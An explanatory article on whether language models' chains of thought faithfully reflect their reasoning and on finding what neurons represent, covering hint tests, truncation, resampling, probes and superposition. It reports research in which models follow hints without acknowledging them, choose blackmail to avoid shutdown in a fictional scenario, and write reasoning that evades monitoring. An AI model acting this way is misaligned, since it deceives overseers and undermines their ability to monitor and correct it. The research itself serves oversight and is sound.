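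## Checking the reasoning a model writes out

A chain of thought is the reasoning steps that a language model writes before its final answer. Quanta Magazine describes reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from each other, and a chain of thought looks like this. It is in plain language and often contains false starts and corrections. Many researchers accept it as an account of how the model reached its answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought, 244 also treated them as a way to interpret the model. The figure was 16 of 42 among the papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 among those on autonomous systems.

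A transformer adds each token it writes to its own input, so an early reasoning step can affect everything written after it, including the answer. But the user's question stays in the input too, and when the model writes its answer, attention heads can draw on the question, or on a passing remark by the user, as easily as on the written steps. The steps may therefore be only one of several influences on the answer, or may not influence it at all.

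### Plausible, faithful, or needed for the answer

A chain of thought is plausible if its steps look like a sensible way to reach the answer. It is faithful if it states the factors that produced the answer. The answer depends on the chain of thought if changing the chain of thought would change the answer.

Suppose a model would choose C on a physics question, but when the user adds "I think it's B", it writes a plausible argument from the conservation of energy and chooses B. The argument is unfaithful because it leaves out the user's remark. The answer may still depend on the argument, since the model might go back to C if somebody deleted it. Written reasoning can also be accurate without affecting the answer. A model might write "I remember that the capital of France is Paris", which could be an accurate account of how it got the answer, and give the same answer with that sentence removed.

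Reading a model's written reasoning only tells you whether it is plausible, and plausible text is persuasive. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of users who could not check the answers themselves. Seeing the chain of thought, or a summary of it, made them more likely to accept both correct and incorrect answers.

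### Planting a hint

Researchers can test faithfulness by adding a cause whose effect is easy to measure. Zaman and Srivastava use one version of this test in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025). They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. They then pick one of the other options at random and ask again, starting with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B." They count only the cases where the model switches to the hinted option. A second language model reads the chain of thought in each of these cases and decides whether it attributes the answer to the hint. If 100 answers switch and 30 of the chains of thought credit the hint, the score is 30%.

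Some of those switches would have happened without the hint, because a model often gives different answers when asked the same question twice. Suppose each question has four options and, besides the 100 switches to the hinted option, 40 answers switch to one of the two other options. That is 20 per option, so about 20 of the 100 switches were probably also due to chance. If all 30 mentions come from the remaining 80, the corrected score is 37.5%. This correction assumes that chance switches spread evenly over the wrong answers, which is doubtful when one is much more plausible than the others.

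Miles Turpin and his colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023 by putting biased worked examples in the prompt, such as a series in which the correct option was always (A). Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) recount in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that the models' answers followed the bias, but their written reasoning gave another explanation and never mentioned it.

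Those models wrote short explanations on request. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, published in 2025 by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, tested reasoning models, which write much more. It used six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. With a hint that presented the answer as the product of unauthorised access to a computer system, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The texts that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

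These percentages also depend on which model judges the texts. On the same DeepSeek-R1 texts, Claude 3 Opus finds much less acknowledgement than the newer Claude Opus 4.8, and there are no correct labels to show which judge is right. Judges also need a rule for texts that mention the hint without relying on it. *Lie to Me* (2026) tells its judges to answer no if the model mentions the hint only to dismiss it or to check it independently. This rule is sensible, but the judges see only 4,000 characters of each text and could miss an acknowledgement in the rest.

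The result also depends on which text the judge reads. Many reasoning models write long "thinking" and then a separate answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. The thinking mentioned the hint in 87.9% of these cases, but the answer mentioned it in only 32.9%. The 87.9% comes from a keyword search, so it includes texts that mention the hint without stating that it was used. Even so, a user who sees only the answer will miss many acknowledgements in the thinking.

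A model can acknowledge a hint explicitly. *CRoS* (2026) proposes a training method meant to make chains of thought more faithful. In one of its examples, the model works out the correct answer, notes that the metadata gives 0.24609375 instead, and adopts that wrong figure. A model trained by a different method also switches to 0.24609375 but never mentions the metadata. A reader of the second text would look for a mistake in the arithmetic, although the error came from the hint in the metadata.

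Zaman and Srivastava argue that the hint test wrongly classes incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A transformer's computation is spread over very many activations, so a few paragraphs have to leave most of it out. In some of the models they tested, more than half of the texts that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Allowing the models to write more also made them much more likely to mention the hint.

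In the hint test, the written reasoning leaves out the cause that changed the answer. This omission is not a lie, and the text may report other causes correctly, but it can still mislead a reader. Suppose a doctor asks why a model recommended a drug, and the model would have recommended a different one without a remark in the notes. An explanation that lists only the drug's merits is misleading even if every sentence in it is true.

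### Cutting and corrupting the steps

To test whether a model's answer depends on the reasoning it writes out, Lanham and colleagues changed that reasoning. They used an Anthropic model with 175 billion weights and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question they collected 100 chains of thought, usually three to six sentences long. They cut each chain off after zero sentences, one, two and so on, and had the model answer immediately.

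In another experiment, they replaced one sentence of the model's reasoning with a mistaken version and let the model continue from there. In one question, 30% of Huhulians own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of all Huhulians own at least four. When they changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model went on to calculate 6%. Since 6% was not among the options, it picked 4.67%, although 7.2% is slightly nearer. The model's answer therefore depended on the altered sentence.

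The table shows some of the results. To get the scores in the last two columns, Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the changed text led to the original answer against how much of the text they had left intact, then measured the area above the curve. A score of 0 means that the changes never affected the answer.

| Questions | Accuracy without written steps | Accuracy with them | Score for cutting | Score for added mistakes |
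|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On the algebra questions, the chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On the school science questions it did so less than 10% of the time, so the text mostly explained an answer the model would have given anyway. On LogiQA, the written steps changed many answers but hardly improved accuracy, so they must have made about as many answers wrong as they corrected.

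Later researchers often measure probabilities instead of counting changed answers. *LIFT* (2025) gives the score for cutting a text $r_1, \dots, r_n$ just before step $i$ as

$$s_i = \log p(a \mid q, r_1, \dots, r_n) - \log p(a \mid q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

where $q$ is the question and $a$ the answer. If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 after the whole text and 0.3 after the first two steps, the score for step 3 is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. This measures the effect of step 3 and everything after it together, not of step 3 alone.

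When a planted mistake doesn't change the model's answer, the result is harder to interpret. The model may have ignored the written reasoning, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it, as a careful reasoner would. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reduces the problem by deleting all the steps after the corrupted one, so the model can't recover the answer from the original later steps.

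If the answer does change, it depends on the written reasoning, but the model may not be using the meaning of the text. Lanham and colleagues tested two other explanations. One is that writing more tokens helps only because it gives a transformer more computation before it answers, but replacing the steps with rows of dots did not improve accuracy. The other is that the wording carries information in a code that people can't read, but paraphrasing the steps left accuracy about the same. This model therefore probably benefited from the meaning of the steps.

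They also found that, on seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-weight model changed its answer after writing out steps more often than the 175-billion-weight model did. On addition problems, the written steps mattered less as the models grew or the sums got easier. This makes sense if a model depends on written steps mainly when it can't do the task without them. A problem that was hard for a 2023 model can be easy for a 2026 one, so these figures are weak evidence of how much current models rely on written steps.

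### Resampling from a given step

A researcher may insert a sentence that the model would never have written there. Resampling avoids this by having the model write the alternatives. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) have a model finish a chain of thought 100 times from just before a given sentence, writing a new sentence in its place each time, and another 100 times from just after the original sentence. If the sentence affects the final answer, the two sets of answers should differ.

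Some of the new sentences will only reword the original, so Bogdan and colleagues keep those that differ enough in meaning. The importance of sentence $S$ is then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(\text{answer} \mid S \text{ replaced})\ \|\ p(\text{answer} \mid S \text{ kept})\,\big]$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is 0 if they are identical. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the model gets 90 of 100 right with the sentence and 50 of 100 right without it. The importance is $0.5\log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5\log(0.5/0.1)$, or about 0.51.

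They applied this to a small sample of 20 chains of thought, all written by one 14-billion-weight reasoning model on ten hard mathematics problems. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, such as those beginning "Wait", mattered more than sentences that did calculations. But when the researchers interrupted the model and forced it to answer at once, as Lanham and colleagues had done, the calculations mattered most. The results are compatible. Once a model has written that it will convert a number to decimal, it will almost certainly do so, so resampling from the calculation gives the same calculation again. But a model interrupted when it has only the plan doesn't yet have the result. Which step is "important" therefore depends on whether you want to know what determined the model's approach or what gave it the information for its answer.

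*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) used resampling to check whether a reason that models gave for a choice affected that choice. In a fictional scenario where a model can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, chains of thought sometimes include an apparent motive, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." In four reasoning models, such sentences were the easiest kind to remove, usually disappearing for good after one to four rounds of resampling. Their absence hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail (an importance of about 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had more effect.

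Macar and colleagues suggest that what the model writes about survival is closer to a rationalisation than a cause of its plan. This is good evidence about the sentences but weaker evidence about the motive, because if something in the network favours the model's survival, it could affect the plan directly, even if the model never writes about survival.

The study also casts doubt on results from inserted sentences. The researchers tried to discourage blackmail by adding sentences of doubt or ethical concern. Sentences written by hand or by other models had little effect on the final choice. Sentences with similar meaning that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. So when an answer doesn't change after someone else's edit, the reason may only be that the model didn't use a sentence that was out of place. Lanham and colleagues used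 a different model to write the mistakes they inserted, so their scores may understate how much the answers depended on the written reasoning.

Macar and colleagues then studied hints that the written reasoning never mentions. They found 40 questions where a professor's supposed opinion made a model at least 10 percentage points more likely to choose a particular wrong answer. For each question, they took one piece of reasoning in which the model followed the hint without acknowledging it. They pasted the first sentence of that reasoning, then the first two, and so on, into a prompt with no hint, and had the model finish each version 100 times. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they pasted in more sentences, and the rise was usually gradual. The hint had slightly biased many ordinary choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider, rather than producing one absurd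 step. For example, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when there was a hint.

These texts are unfaithful because none of them mentions the hint, yet the answers depend on the texts. A reader who checked each step for a mistake might not find the cause in any single step, because it was spread over the whole argument.

### Should anyone read the steps as thought?

In a position paper for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues argue that nobody should treat a model's intermediate tokens as a record of reasoning that a user can interpret. They accept that writing these tokens improves the model's answers. But they argue that when DeepSeek-R1 writes "aha", it has not had the sudden realisation that the word would indicate in a person. The model may be copying how people use the word in its training data.

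Ordinary chains of thought are hard to check, so the researchers used mazes in their main experiment. A\* is a standard algorithm for finding the shortest path, and a program can verify each of its steps. The researchers trained transformers on mazes together with A\*'s steps and the correct path. The models often wrote invalid steps but still found a correct path. The researchers then trained other models on data that paired each maze with the steps from an unrelated maze. These models solved about as many mazes as those trained on the correct steps, or more. Accuracy fell only when the training data mixed correct and swapped steps. Consistent text seems to have helped the models even when it made no sense as an explanation of the path.

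This is strong evidence that text can improve a model's answers without being meaningful. It is much weaker evidence about large language models, because the maze models learned only from mazes, whereas a language model has learned from a great deal of prose in which the steps of an argument usually bear on its conclusion. Kambhampati and colleagues do report similar results for pretrained language models, which sometimes answered better after fine-tuning on incorrect steps than on correct ones. These results show that meaningful steps are not necessary, but a model may still use the meaning of steps that have it. *Beyond Semantics* (2025), which takes the same position, allows that the tokens may be informative to researchers who study the network's mechanism.

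In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argues that a model's chain of thought has practical value. METR compares it to a scratchpad, a tool for tasks that need memory or planning. A model can take in a hint such as "a Stanford professor indicates the answer is A" without writing anything down, so there is little reason to expect the hint to appear in the chain of thought. If the hint is a puzzle that the model can't solve without writing, some of the work has to appear there.

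To test this, METR wrote 131 clues, from very simple to complex, and paired them with mathematics questions that the models had failed ten times out of ten. The answers were whole numbers and the questions were not multiple choice, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. METR also relaxed the definition of faithfulness so that a model passes if it shows each step of working out the clue, even if it doesn't acknowledge the clue itself. For example, if the clue reads "answer is 7 + 8 \* 2", a model can write that it saw the multiplication in a dream and still pass by showing each step to 23. Among 21,272 runs with clues that required written reasoning, METR found only three where the text plausibly showed neither the steps nor the use of a clue.

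METR then gave another model, o3, the questions and the chains of thought but not the clues, and asked it whether the first model had used a clue. o3 detected 99.3% of the runs with a clue and correctly identified 96.2% of the runs without one. It did almost as well on clues simple enough to need no written reasoning, even though the chains of thought in those runs were often unfaithful by the strict definition.

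One limitation is that METR used an unnatural prompt to get models to use the clues reliably, since they often ignored them otherwise. This prompt may have made the models more likely to disclose that they used the clues. The detector's errors would also matter more in practice. If 10 of 10,000 runs used a clue, the detector would probably catch all 10, but it would also flag about 380 runs that didn't.

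METR and Kambhampati and colleagues disagree less than they seem to. Both treat the text as a tool for the model, not as an account of its thoughts. Kambhampati and colleagues are mainly worried about users who trust an answer because the steps sound right, and METR's results give no reason to think that is safe. METR wants to know whether an observer can detect a particular kind of behaviour, and in its experiments the observer usually could. But training can change how useful the text is to an observer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, because Astra had more control over what it wrote and was less likely to include incriminating information. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, evades such monitoring even better in some tests, according to the system card that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and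 Sol*.

### People's explanations of themselves

People also give sincere, plausible but wrong explanations of why they did something, which psychologists call confabulation. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, which would be a score of 0% on a hint test. When the experimenters asked directly whether position could have had an effect, nearly all of the shoppers denied it.

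Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often don't observe the causes of their choices, and instead report what would usually be a good reason for such a choice. In other experiments, people's accounts of what had influenced them closely resembled the guesses of outsiders who had only read a description of the situation. A model may be doing something similar when it writes that it carried the one but internally added the numbers some other way, since people usually explain addition by describing carrying.

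Choice-blindness experiments go further by changing what people believe they chose. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they chose it, but sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other one. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they had not made, and some pointed to details found only in the wrong photograph. One man who had picked a woman without earrings explained that he liked earrings. When Macar and colleagues pasted one run's reasoning into another, the model also continued from steps it hadn't produced, although unlike the people in the experiment, it had no earlier choice to remember.

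The shoppers, however, explained a choice after making it. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it is more like thinking aloud while solving a problem. In 1980 Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that such reports can be reliable if people just voice what is in their working memory, and that Nisbett and Wilson's findings apply mainly to people who have to explain themselves afterwards. This resembles METR's argument about models. Somebody multiplying 343 by 822 aloud has to keep track of the intermediate results, so the words will probably reflect the calculation. But people have no steps to report when they recognise a friend's face, and will probably make up a reason if pressed for one.

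So an unfaithful explanation does not by itself show that a model works differently from a person. To compare them fairly, researchers would give a person and a model the same question and hint, ask both to reason aloud, and score the transcripts by the same rule. The stocking study can't replace that experiment, because people may notice a professor's opinion more easily than the effect of an item's position in a row. When a model's transcript leaves out a cause, researchers can also look for it in the model's activations.

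## Finding what a model represents

While a language model adds 47 and 28, each of its layers holds several thousand unlabeled numbers, called activations, at every position in the text. If the model has computed that the units column carries a 1, some of these activations should differ from what they would be without a carry. Researchers call such an intermediate result a feature. They also use the word for a property of the input, such as the language of a sentence.

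The simplest way to look for features is to inspect one neuron at a time, which assumes that single neurons stand for things a person can recognise. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a given piece of information from the activations. Training one requires the researcher to know what to look for and to have labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few features from a long list that it learns. It needs no labels, but it assumes that the activations are sums of that kind.

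### Training a probe

To look for the carry, a researcher could give a model several thousand sums, record the activations $x$ at one layer, and label each sum by whether its units column carries. A linear probe learns one weight for each activation, and a constant $b$:

$$p(\text{carry}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

Gradient descent fits $w$ and $b$ on most of the sums, and the researcher measures the probe's accuracy on the rest. If the accuracy is high, $w$ is a direction in the activations that separates sums with a carry from sums without one.

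A high score does not prove that the model works out the carry, because the probe may be predicting it from the digits. Suppose the layer contains only the last digit of the first number. If that digit is 9, nine sums in ten will carry, and if it is 1, one in ten will. A probe that predicts the carry from this digit alone is right 75% of the time. If the layer contains the last digits of both numbers, a linear probe can score 100% by adding them and checking whether the total reaches ten, even if the model never does this.

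In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks as a check on how much of a probe's accuracy comes from what the probe itself learns. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the representations of ELMo, a language model that predates BERT. For the control task they assigned each word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them correctly must have memorised which word has which label.

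A linear probe got about 97% of the real labels right and about 71% of the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer got about 97% and 93%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two scores selectivity. The second probe's low selectivity means it could have reached most of its accuracy on the real labels by memorising words, which accuracy alone would not reveal. Which layer of ELMo looks best also depends on the measure. Probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate, while probes on the second were clearly more selective.

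Even a probe with high selectivity may be computing the carry itself instead of reading it from the model. A linear probe can add two digits, but it could not fit random labels for all 100 possible pairs of last digits, so it would look selective. Probes also can't show whether the model uses the information, which requires an intervention.

### The board inside an Othello model

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the player then flips the trapped discs to their own colour. In 2022 Kenneth Li and his colleagues trained a small transformer on about 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of squares, such as "F5", with no description of the board or the rules, yet the model learned to produce a legal next move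 almost without error.

It might have done this by learning which sequences of squares tend to follow each other, or by keeping track of the board. Li and his colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong on about 2% of squares at the model's best layer, compared with about 26% for probes trained on a network with random weights. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20%. So the model seemed to represent the board, but in a complicated form.

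Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found in 2023 that linear probes could read the board almost perfectly if the squares were labelled "mine", "yours" and "empty". The model predicts both players' moves, and the next move depends on whether each disc belongs to the player about to move, whatever its colour. A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn, so no weighted sum of whose disc it is and whose turn it is gives its colour. Earlier linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict colour.

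The probes show that the board is in the activations, but not how it gets there. *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*, published in 2024 by a group that included Adam Karvonen and Can Rager, traced the board to many separate rules, each covering a few squares. For example, if nobody has played B4 by the time A4 is played, then B4 is empty. The model seems to have learned the consequences of trapping piecemeal, whereas a person learns how trapping works once and applies it anywhere on the board. Together, the model's local rules produce a nearly correct board.

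Keyon Vafa and his colleagues, who tested whether a model of orbits had learned Newton's law, ran a similar test on Othello. When they fine-tuned a model to output the board, it sometimes gave a wrong board that allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. This suggests that the model's training favoured whatever distinguishes legal moves from illegal ones, and that a full representation of the board is partly a by-product, though, as with the orbits, it doesn't show that the information was missing.

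### More features than neurons

A probe can only find what a researcher thought to look for. A researcher without a hypothesis can instead run many inputs through the network and collect the ones that activate a neuron most strongly. If the top hundred images all show dogs, the neuron probably represents dogs.

Many neurons respond to several things that look unrelated to people, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives the example of a neuron in an image model that fired for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. For some years the leading explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) explains that the directions must overlap because a network with more independent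 concepts than neurons cannot give every concept a direction at right angles to all the others.

The smallest interesting case has three features and two dimensions. Anthropic researchers studied cases like it in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). The directions are as far apart as possible when they are 120 degrees from each other:

$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

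The overlap between any two of them is their dot product, $\cos 120^\circ = -0.5$. If the features have strengths $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, the network stores $x = a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + a_3 d_3$. It can read the first feature back by taking the dot product of $x$ with $d_1$:

$$x \cdot d_1 = a_1 - 0.5\,a_2 - 0.5\,a_3$$

The last two terms are interference. When only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Many networks replace negative values with zero, which turns the readings into 1, 0 and 0, matching the features' actual strengths. When the first two features are both active with strength 1, the readings become 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the network identifies the right features at half their strength. If the second feature's strength is only 0.4, its reading is −0.1, which is replaced with zero, and the feature is lost. If all three are equally active,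 they cancel out and the network stores nothing.

This interference is tolerable if features are rarely active together. Suppose each of the three features is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others. Two or more are then active on about 3 inputs in 10,000. A network that kept two features at right angles and left out the third would miss that feature on 100 inputs in 10,000, so superposition is much better. If each feature is active on half of all inputs, two or more are active together on half of all inputs, and interference is frequent.

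The overlaps can be far smaller with more dimensions. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.016 when $d$ is 4,096. If $k$ other features are active with strength 1, their interference with any one reading is typically about $\sqrt{k/d}$. That comes to 0.16 for 100 active features, which a network can mostly filter out, and 0.49 for 1,000, which would obscure many real signals.

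If superposition is common in neurons, inspecting them one at a time is a poor way to find what a model represents. In the example above, the first coordinate of $x$ changes with all three features, so any label a researcher gives it means different things depending on the values of those features.

### Learning the list of features

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the features from the mixture. It takes a list of activations $x$, computes a strength $f_i \geq 0$ for each feature on its list, and rebuilds the activations as $\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i d_i$, where each $d_i$ is a learned direction of length 1 and $b$ is a constant. The list is usually many times longer than $x$. Training minimises

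$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term measures how badly $\hat{x}$ matches the original activations. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero on any given input. The researcher chooses $\lambda$ to balance the two. A small value makes $\hat{x}$ accurate but leaves too many features active to interpret, while a large value leaves few features active but loses some of the information in the original activations.

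The three directions at 120 degrees show why the second term is necessary. They add up to zero, so the activations $(1, 0)$ equal both $d_1$ and $2d_1 + d_2 + d_3$. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the penalty is $\lambda$ for the first and $4\lambda$ for the second, so training favours the first. This is the right choice if features are rarely active together. The penalty also makes the autoencoder's feature values too low. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the loss is 0.20 when $f_1$ has its true value of 1, but 0.19 when $f_1$ is 0.9.

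The learned features have no names, so a person or a language model has to look at the inputs that activate each one and describe what those inputs have in common, just as with neurons. In 2023, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* compared the interpretability of features and neurons in a small one-layer language model. A rater scored them on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it, and the median feature scored 12.

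Sparse autoencoders have also found features in image models. Researchers already knew that InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014, has a family of neurons that detect curves at different angles, with some angles missing. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find features that filled some of these gaps, and to split some polysemantic neurons into features with clearer meanings.

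However, the list depends on choices that have nothing to do with the model. A longer list tends to divide one feature into several narrower ones. Readable features also appear in networks with random weights, so being readable doesn't show that a feature was learned. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined transcoders, close relatives of sparse autoencoders that learn to predict a layer's output from its input. Many of the transcoders' features duplicated single neurons. The rest included additional interpretable concepts, but these varied between training runs with different random starts. If two equally good runs give different lists, it is hard to say that either is the one the network uses.

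### The neuron for cats and cars

The neuron that fired for cat faces and car fronts is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and four colleagues presented it in *Zoom In* (2020) as a neuron that mixed unrelated concepts. They also showed a car detector whose output seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next layer. They interpreted this as superposition. On that view, the network had stored the car feature in dog neurons because cars and dogs rarely interfere with each other, and later neurons could recover the car from the combination. Both examples helped persuade researchers to stop studying neurons directly and train sparse autoencoders instead.

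Cammarata withdrew this reading in an essay on 15 October 2026. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that no later neuron reads the supposed car signal from the dog neurons, and Cammarata says he knows of no other published circuit of the same kind. He also looked again at a grid of images for 4e:55, which he had seen hundreds of times, and asked what one thing they might have in common. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *I Can See Everything*, he concludes that 4e:55 is a V-shape neuron. A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and the front of a car seen at an angle comes to a similar point.

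The new description covers cases that "cats and cars" does not. The neuron also fires for fox faces and V-shaped flames, while round shapes lower its activation, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The pool table is the more persuasive example, because nobody would expect it from a neuron that simply responded to two kinds of object. Cammarata's 30 October revision of the essay makes clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they share, as HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports.

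An association can look arbitrary because the observer chose the wrong category. Cats and cars seem unrelated when people sort photographs by the objects in them, but they have similar outlines, and a person can see the resemblance once someone points it out. The mix of cats and cars was therefore poor evidence that the network groups things in a way no human could follow. Cammarata describes a similar case in a language model, where a neuron fired on words containing "pr", on strings of encoded web addresses and on some Bengali. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, they also turned out to be "pr" words.

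Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and choose a category so loose that it fits almost any collection of images. "Pointy" is fairly loose. A category is better supported if it correctly predicts how the neuron responds to images that weren't used to come up with it, including images that shouldn't make it fire. As with the paired items that reveal shortcuts, researchers could test 4e:55 by comparing its responses to cats photographed from angles that hide the V and to V shapes that belong to neither cats nor cars. If the neuron fires equally for plain V shapes and for cats, the outline explains its behaviour. If it still fires for cats without the V, it is responding to something about cats as well.

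Cammarata thinks neurons with several meanings usually start with one and branch out into related ones, a process he calls recursive generalization. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron could easily mistake it for an arbitrary mixture.

He also retrained versions of InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were interpretable, but he judges that 99–100% of them are in a version with later architectural improvements and the same size and training data. He then varied the size of the network by a factor of 300. If networks represent unrelated things in the same neuron because they have too few neurons, the small versions should have had more neurons that respond to unrelated things. Instead, their neurons had broader meanings, such as one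 neuron for many kinds of car where the larger versions had several. This is better evidence against superposition in that network than any single neuron could be, although it depends on one enthusiastic researcher's judgement of what counts as interpretable.

Superposition may still happen in transformers. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that transformers probably do something like it in the residual stream but not in their neurons, where the interference would be too great. The residual stream also needs much more compression. In a model with 32 layers, each with four neurons per residual stream dimension, 128 neurons write to the stream for every dimension it has. The calculation with three directions may therefore describe the residual stream well, even if it was the wrong explanation for the cat-and-car neuron.

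### How many neurons have one meaning?

Cammarata's essay also reports preliminary audits of language models. In Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In GPT-2 XL, an older model with 307,200 neurons, he estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI put the figure for the same model at 1.7%.

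As Mowshowitz says, the fiftyfold increase from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. The figures come from different models, and the later audits also had much better tools. The 70% figure is for GPT-2 XL again, which removes the difference in models. Chance can't explain that figure either, because the standard error for a sample of 500 is about 2 points.

The biggest difference is in what was counted. In 2023 a language model wrote a description of each neuron, and a simulation based on that description predicted the neuron's activations on other text. A neuron counted towards the 1.7% only if the predictions had a correlation of at least 0.7 with the real activations, enough to account for about half of the variation. The new audits test whether a neuron has one main job. A neuron that fires strongly at mentions of the Titanic and weakly at fifty other kinds of word has one main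 job, but a simulation based only on the Titanic could predict its activations badly. Counting poles instead of neurons also affects the percentages, because a neuron with positive activations for ships and negative ones for recipes counts as two poles with one job each.

Cammarata acknowledges much of this. In a note on the 90% figure, he explains that it depends on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single thing. A Titanic neuron, for example, also activates weakly for other voyages and steam engines. Looking only at strong activations in small samples, he estimates that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. He recommends treating any such number as a rough guide.

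Neel Nanda, who worked on the Othello probes and now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. IBTimes UK reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, and that he does not think it significantly changes the big picture. The "do it yourself" neuron illustrates the disagreement. Its history explains why its meanings are together, but anyone predicting when it will fire still has to know all of them.

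Nanda's other objection is that we may understand some of what a neuron does, but it is hard to guarantee that we have missed nothing. This would be true even if every neuron had one clear meaning. In Hindustan Times, he gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that forms part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. A million neurons form about 500 billion pairs, so nobody can check the combinations by hand.

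MIT Technology Review also interviewed sceptics, according to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it does not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' computation. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because a neuron's label is only a small part of an explanation. Similarly, someone could define nearly every word in a contract without knowing what happens if one party breaks it.

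### The technical paper

Potts's description was fair when he gave it, and Cammarata himself calls the essay a working hypothesis. The promised technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on 10 November. It studmies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is neither of the models audited in the essay, so it doesn't confirm the 90% or 70% figures but provides more specific tests in their place.

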